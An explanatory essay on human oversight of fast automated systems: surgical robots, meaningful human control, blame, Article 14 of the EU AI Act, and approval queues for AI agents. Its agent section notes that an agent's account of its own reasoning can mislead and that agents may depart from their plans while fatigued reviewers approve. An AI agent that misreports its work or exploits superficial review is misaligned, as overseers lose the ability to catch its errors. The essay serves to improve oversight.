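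Finally, firms may widen their limits to gain an advantage over more careful rivals. Ghanem expects organisations to remove a human approval step once it becomes a bottleneck. An automatic check takes far less time than a person's approval, so firms gain less by removing it. A rule that binds every firm, such as the market access rule, also helps because it prevents careful firms from losing business to careless ones.

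A common rule is not enough by itself. The rule had applied to Knight since July 2011, and the firm's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. But they had not considered what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. Such a rule therefore needs someone to test whether the limits stop the machine. Ghanem would also record the name of the person responsible each time an envelope is widened. That makes it harder to relax a limit unnoticed, although a manager under enough pressure may still relax one despite being named.

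### From a market pause to an operating room

Some features of a market pause carry over to surgery. A surgical robot could stop cutting automatically when its needle came too close to an artery, without waiting for anyone to find out why. It should take a new image before resuming, because the old plan may no longer fit. Designers should also check which connected equipment keeps running after a stop. Just as the E-Mini pause did not stop trading in individual shares, halting the kidney robot's arms does not switch off the current in its needle.

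The main difference between pausing trading and pausing surgery is that a bleeding patient gets worse during the pause. If a patient loses 200 ml of blood a minute (an invented rate), they lose about 17 ml in a five-second pause but a litre, about a fifth of an adult's blood, in a five-minute one. During a pause in trading, investors may lose the chance to sell, but buy orders can build up and the market may reopen in a better state. An exchange can also cancel a bad trade afterwards, whereas a surgeon can at best repair a bad cut.

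A surgical limit therefore has to specify both where the limit is and what the robot does on reaching it. If an instrument is pressing on a torn vessel, for example, the surgeon might have authorised the robot in advance to keep pressing within a set range of force, call for help and do nothing else until someone takes over. The limit would then prevent a new injury without stopping treatment of the existing one, but only while the pressure controls the bleeding. The bedside team would still have to be ready to take over within that time.

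## When human oversight of fast decisions is real

A surgeon can approve a robot's plan, set its limits and watch it throughout, yet have only a quarter of a second to stop the needle if it turns towards an artery. That is too little time to prevent the injury, even though the surgeon decided much of what the robot would do. Whether this counts as real control affects what surgeons can honestly promise patients and who should answer for an injury.

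### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

They argue that a person's presence is not enough for control, because someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on may have no information or options. Even a person whose actions affect the outcome may lack control if they cannot judge what the machine can do.

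Their own account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help someone, but the phobia stops that reason from affecting what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the decision process of the people who use it, which leads to two conditions:

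- **Tracking:** the machine responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the relevant facts, so it would behave differently if these were different.
- **Tracing:** the machine's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, with what *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, quotes as "a proper moral understanding".

A machine can give correct results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

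The simpler version of the Johns Hopkins kidney robot had a similar defect. A surgeon chooses where to cut based on the tumour's position, but this robot tracked the suction cup instead. The better version tracked the tumour between cuts but not during them.

Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent. For example, the engineers may know that the robot locates tumours with an error of about 2 mm and expect the surgeon to correct for it, while the surgeon believes the boundary on the screen is exact. Although they each understand part of the system, none of them understands the risk of the cut.

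Neither condition requires anyone to intervene during the action. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classic engineering theories of control, which emphasise the causal link between controller and machine. For example, when two planes are seconds from colliding, pilots by default defer to a collision avoidance system that coordinates the planes' evasive manoeuvres, although they can override it. Much of a pilot's responsibility comes earlier, when they check, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. If the pilot could not have discovered a fault, responsibility may lie with the designers or inspectors.

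Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account does not settle whose reasons a machine should track, or how reliably it should track them. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, so such control does not guarantee a patient's safety.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A different approach focuses on the person overseeing the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary and jointly sufficient for that person to be effective. The last column applies them to a surgeon watching the kidney robot.

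| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A means of intervening that reduces the risk | The robot stops after the needle has reached the tumour |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and deal with it | Healthy tissue hides the tumour, so a bad cut looks normal |
| Self-control | Command of their own actions, without fatigue or intoxication | The surgeon is exhausted at the end of a long operation |
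| Fitting intentions | Motivation to do the job properly | The surgeon is running late and approves plans without studying them |

This list does not include time, but causal power and knowledge are useful only if the overseer has them while harm can still be prevented. A surgeon may therefore meet the conditions for overseeing a slow, visible drift but not a sudden turn towards a nearby artery, however rested and conscientious they are.

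A machine can meet the standard of one account and fail the other. A robot that reliably adjusts to moving tissue within milliseconds, and whose designers and surgeon understand its limits, could be under meaningful human control even though nobody could effectively oversee its individual movements. A crude robot that tracks nothing could have an effective overseer if it moved slowly and its errors were easy to see. A hospital needs to know which kind of control it is relying on, because a stop button does little to protect patients from the fast robot's errors, while patients treated with the crude robot depend on the overseer rather than on careful design.

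*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This test is hard to apply in surgery because serious harms are rare and some appear only later, but it rules out counting a supervisor's presence alone as success.

### Blame when there is no time to act

Wiener argued that people may lose effective control of a machine they can still switch off. A moral argument takes this further:

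1. A person controls an event only if they can affect it while it is happening.
2. A supervisor who cannot complete a response before the point of no return cannot affect the injury.
3. Nobody deserves blame for something they did not control.
4. A supervisor with too little time to respond therefore does not deserve blame for the injury.

A person can be in control of an event without being able to affect it while it is happening. Surgeons make many of their skilled movements too quickly to deliberate about them. A surgeon who nicks an artery during a practised stroke may have had no time to reconsider, yet it would be odd to say they were not in control of their hand.

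Fischer and Ravizza's theory can explain why. The stroke comes from trained habits that respond to reasons, such as the surgeon's habit of slowing down near an artery. Years of practice have made those habits the surgeon's own. A defender of fast robots can then argue that people control a robot in the same way, through training, planning and pre-authorised limits.

This defence is partly right, but a surgeon has far better evidence about their own habits than about a robot's neural network. Other people trained the network, and the surgeon may not know whether it responds to the tumour or to something that usually appears with one, just as an image classifier may identify wolves by the snow behind them. Control through design is credible to the extent that somebody has tested what the robot responds to and the surgeon knows the results.

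It is harder to dispute that a supervisor who responds too late cannot affect the injury. But they could still deserve blame if they had time to limit the bleeding afterwards and didn't.

Someone who has no time to prevent a harm can still be responsible for it because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. A surgeon who starts a robot at a speed they know they cannot supervise is in a similar position, even if they are sober and attentive throughout. If the manufacturer wrongly assured the surgeon that there would be time to intervene, more of the responsibility belongs to the manufacturer.

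So a supervisor should not be blamed for failing to stop what nobody could have stopped, but may still deserve blame for having relied on being able to stop it. Sometimes nobody deserves blame, because even well-tested treatment that a patient has accepted can go wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions.

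Gaube and colleagues warn that the same problem arises when oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm but not the agency to do it. A stop button that nobody could press in time is a clear example. It could leave the surgeon worse off than having no button, because a lawyer could ask why the surgeon had not pressed it.

De Snaijer explains in *Trusting Robots* that, under Swiss criminal law, members of a surgical team may normally trust one another to take due care, so each is responsible mostly for their own conduct. No statute or case clearly settles whether this principle covers robots, but De Snaijer concludes that it does not, mainly because a robot cannot be criminally responsible. A surgeon who delegates a step to a robot is therefore responsible for what the robot does.

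The law makes some allowance for time. Nobody is to blame for failing to do the humanly impossible, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court counts the time available to a physician among the circumstances that determine the duty of care. But people must also refrain from tasks that exceed their abilities. A surgeon who had too little time to stop the robot might therefore not be liable for stopping it too late, but could still be liable for using it at all.

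De Snaijer proposes letting surgeons rely on certified robots much as they rely on colleagues. This would be fairer to a surgeon who had no reason to suspect a fault. However, certification shows only that a type of robot passed its tests, and a certified robot may still locate the tumour incorrectly in a particular patient. A sensible version of the rule would end the surgeon's protection at the first visible sign of trouble. De Snaijer also limits the argument to robots that the surgeon still partly controls.

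Apart from any criminal negligence case, injured patients can also seek compensation from manufacturers and hospitals. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) argues that more autonomous robots make it less clear who is liable, since surgeon, support staff and manufacturer increasingly share in performing and overseeing the operation. The paper suggests "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard terms that divide responsibilities between buyers and sellers in international trade. Such terms might state, for example, that the manufacturer is responsible for the robot's movements during an approved cut and the hospital for maintenance and training. That could prevent disputes between companies, but a contract between a hospital and a manufacturer should not reduce what an injured patient can claim.

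Product-liability law can also make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of negligence. A 2024 EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. Patients will normally still have to show that a defect caused their injury.

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, doubt that responsibility can be assigned to separate people or machines. They see it as arising from the relations between staff, patients, devices and institutions. Their example is a boy with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose therapists consider using a stress-sensing wristband, though they understand little about how it processes its data. This view usefully discourages blaming the nearest person, but it offers little help to a patient who needs to know whom to sue. Their distinction between answering for past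 harm and taking care to prevent future harm is more practical. A hospital can share the work of prevention among many people and still name who must answer for each part if it fails.

### What patients want from a supervising surgeon

Patients want much more from a surgeon than legal accountability. For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, researchers at Vanderbilt University interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control over every part of the process. Most (56%) were highly willing to have an operation in which a robot performed some actions without the surgeon's direct control. Fewer than half were highly willing if the robot controlled the instruments (the paper gives both 43% and 46%), and only 14% were if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled.

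One patient worried about a glitch "that might make it too late for the surgeon to correct". She was describing an intervention window that is too short. Others feared that surgeons would depend on robots and lose the skill to finish an operation without them. When asked what they would need to know before consenting, 98% of respondents wanted to know how the robot would be used, and 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a system failure.

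These percentages are rough because all the patients came from one medical centre, about nine in ten of those approached did not take part, and the interviewers described several benefits of the robots beforehand. The patients were also imagining an operation rather than deciding whether to have one. Even so, telling such patients only that a surgeon will be watching could mislead them. A more honest explanation of the kidney robot's supervision would be that the surgeon checks every cut in advance, has at most about 3 seconds to stop a visible error, and may not see an error near a hidden tumour.

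### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Medical devices that use AI generally count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

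Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Another article requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

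None of this applies to medical devices yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the Council and the Parliament rejected this in May 2026.

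The dispute continues in a separate reform of medical-device law. Under the Commission's text, future rules for devices must take the AI Act's requirements "into account". The German Medical Association (2026) objects that this would allow weaker protection and wants the text to mention human oversight explicitly. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing duplicate AI requirements and asked the Commission for rules tailored to devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants medical institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Its position is not law, so the 2028 date stands for now.

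Some robots may never have to comply with the EU's AI Act. Critics in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) point out that the Act exempts systems already on the market before the deadline unless their makers significantly modify them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the final amendment kept a grace period for existing systems. Medical-device law still covers these robots, but manufacturers have an incentive to launch them before August 2028 and change them as little as possible afterwards.

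A manufacturer could argue that a stop button satisfies Article 14 even if the harm happened faster than anyone could press it, because the Act lists a stop button as one means of interruption and sets no minimum time for a person to respond. The manufacturer could add that human oversight is only one safeguard in the Act, which separately requires risk management and robustness, and that automatic speed limits protect against the fastest dangers.

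The argument about other safeguards is good, but it implies that the button does not deal with those dangers. Article 14 requires effective oversight aimed at preventing or minimising risk, and a button that always works too late does neither for that harm. The better reading is that a stop button can be part of compliance, but not all of it, when the window is shorter than human reaction time. The overseer would then need another effective role, such as approving each cut or setting the distance at which the robot stops itself.

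The kidney robot might also fall short of the wording about a safe state, since the supervisor's stop control leaves the needle's current on.

No court has ruled on this reading, and detailed technical guidance is scarce. The European Parliament's *AI Act* implementation timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that gives manufacturers a presumption of compliance, and that standard covers quality management. A useful standard on oversight would require manufacturers to measure how long supervisors take to intervene and compare this with the time available to prevent each serious harm.

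### Approval queues and AI agents

Oversight can also fail when no single decision is urgent. Someone who approves an AI system's decisions one after another has, on average,

*time per decision = working time / number of decisions*

If a system submits 600 decisions an hour, one reviewer has 6 seconds for each. If a proper review takes a minute, the job needs ten reviewers. A single careful reviewer would finish 60 in the first hour and leave 540 waiting, so a reviewer working alone is under strong pressure to skim or to approve decisions unread.

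Faas and colleagues put people in roughly this position by asking psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make. These are participants' impressions and do not show which method caught the most errors.

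In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and the news site Local Call reported that Israeli officers had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as targets. Unnamed officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine targets independently.

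If the officers' account is accurate, they could refuse a strike but had nowhere near enough time to learn whether it was justified. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that having an operator in the chain of decisions is not enough, because the operator may have little time and incomplete information, and may tend to accept whatever the machine proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving a person does not guarantee effectiveness when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

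AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction, create such queues in ordinary offices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated requests for permission gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. To judge a request properly, a user may need to know the agent's plan, its earlier actions, the tools it used and its intended next steps. Much of this information appears faster than anyone can read it, and an agent's account of its own reasoning can mislead.

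Experience does not solve the problem. The paper cites research in which skilled programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault. Careless approvals could also do lasting damage if developers train later agents on them, because those agents would learn from mistakes that a person had marked as acceptable.

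The kidney robot's supervisor has 3 seconds because the needle is moving. An office agent can often wait for approval, so its reviewer is short of time mainly because someone chose to give one person so many decisions.

### Remedies for superficial approval

The most direct remedy is to ask for fewer approvals, for example by pre-authorising small, reversible changes within set limits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends deliberate pauses at important points and displays that help users regain an understanding of what the agent is doing. It proposes that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them maintain their own skills. These proposals draw on decades of automation research, but the position paper does not test whether they help people catch more of an agent's errors.

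Boredom also matters, because a tedious job makes it hard to meet the condition of fitting intentions. Faas and colleagues developed twelve design considerations from their workshops and from research on what makes work satisfying. The participants wanted clear responsibilities, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. Better jobs may well make reviewers more careful, but the workshops did not measure this.

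Gaube and colleagues would spread oversight over several layers. One person might correct individual outputs as they appear, while developers look for patterns across many cases and compliance officers enforce the rules. Looking for patterns does not require anyone to review everything. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a day, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer carefully checks a random 100. The chance of finding at least one error is about

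*1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%*

Checking a sample at a minute per change takes less than two hours, compared with almost 17 hours for all the changes. But the reviewer would find only two of the 20 errors on average. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an agent is unreliable, but it is unlikely to prevent any particular mistake, so it suits changes that people can reverse.

Organisations can also test whether reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the queue. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If a reviewer approves nine out of ten planted errors, the approval step offers little protection, however complete its records are. The results may overstate how well reviewers usually perform, because people tend to watch more closely when they know a test is coming.
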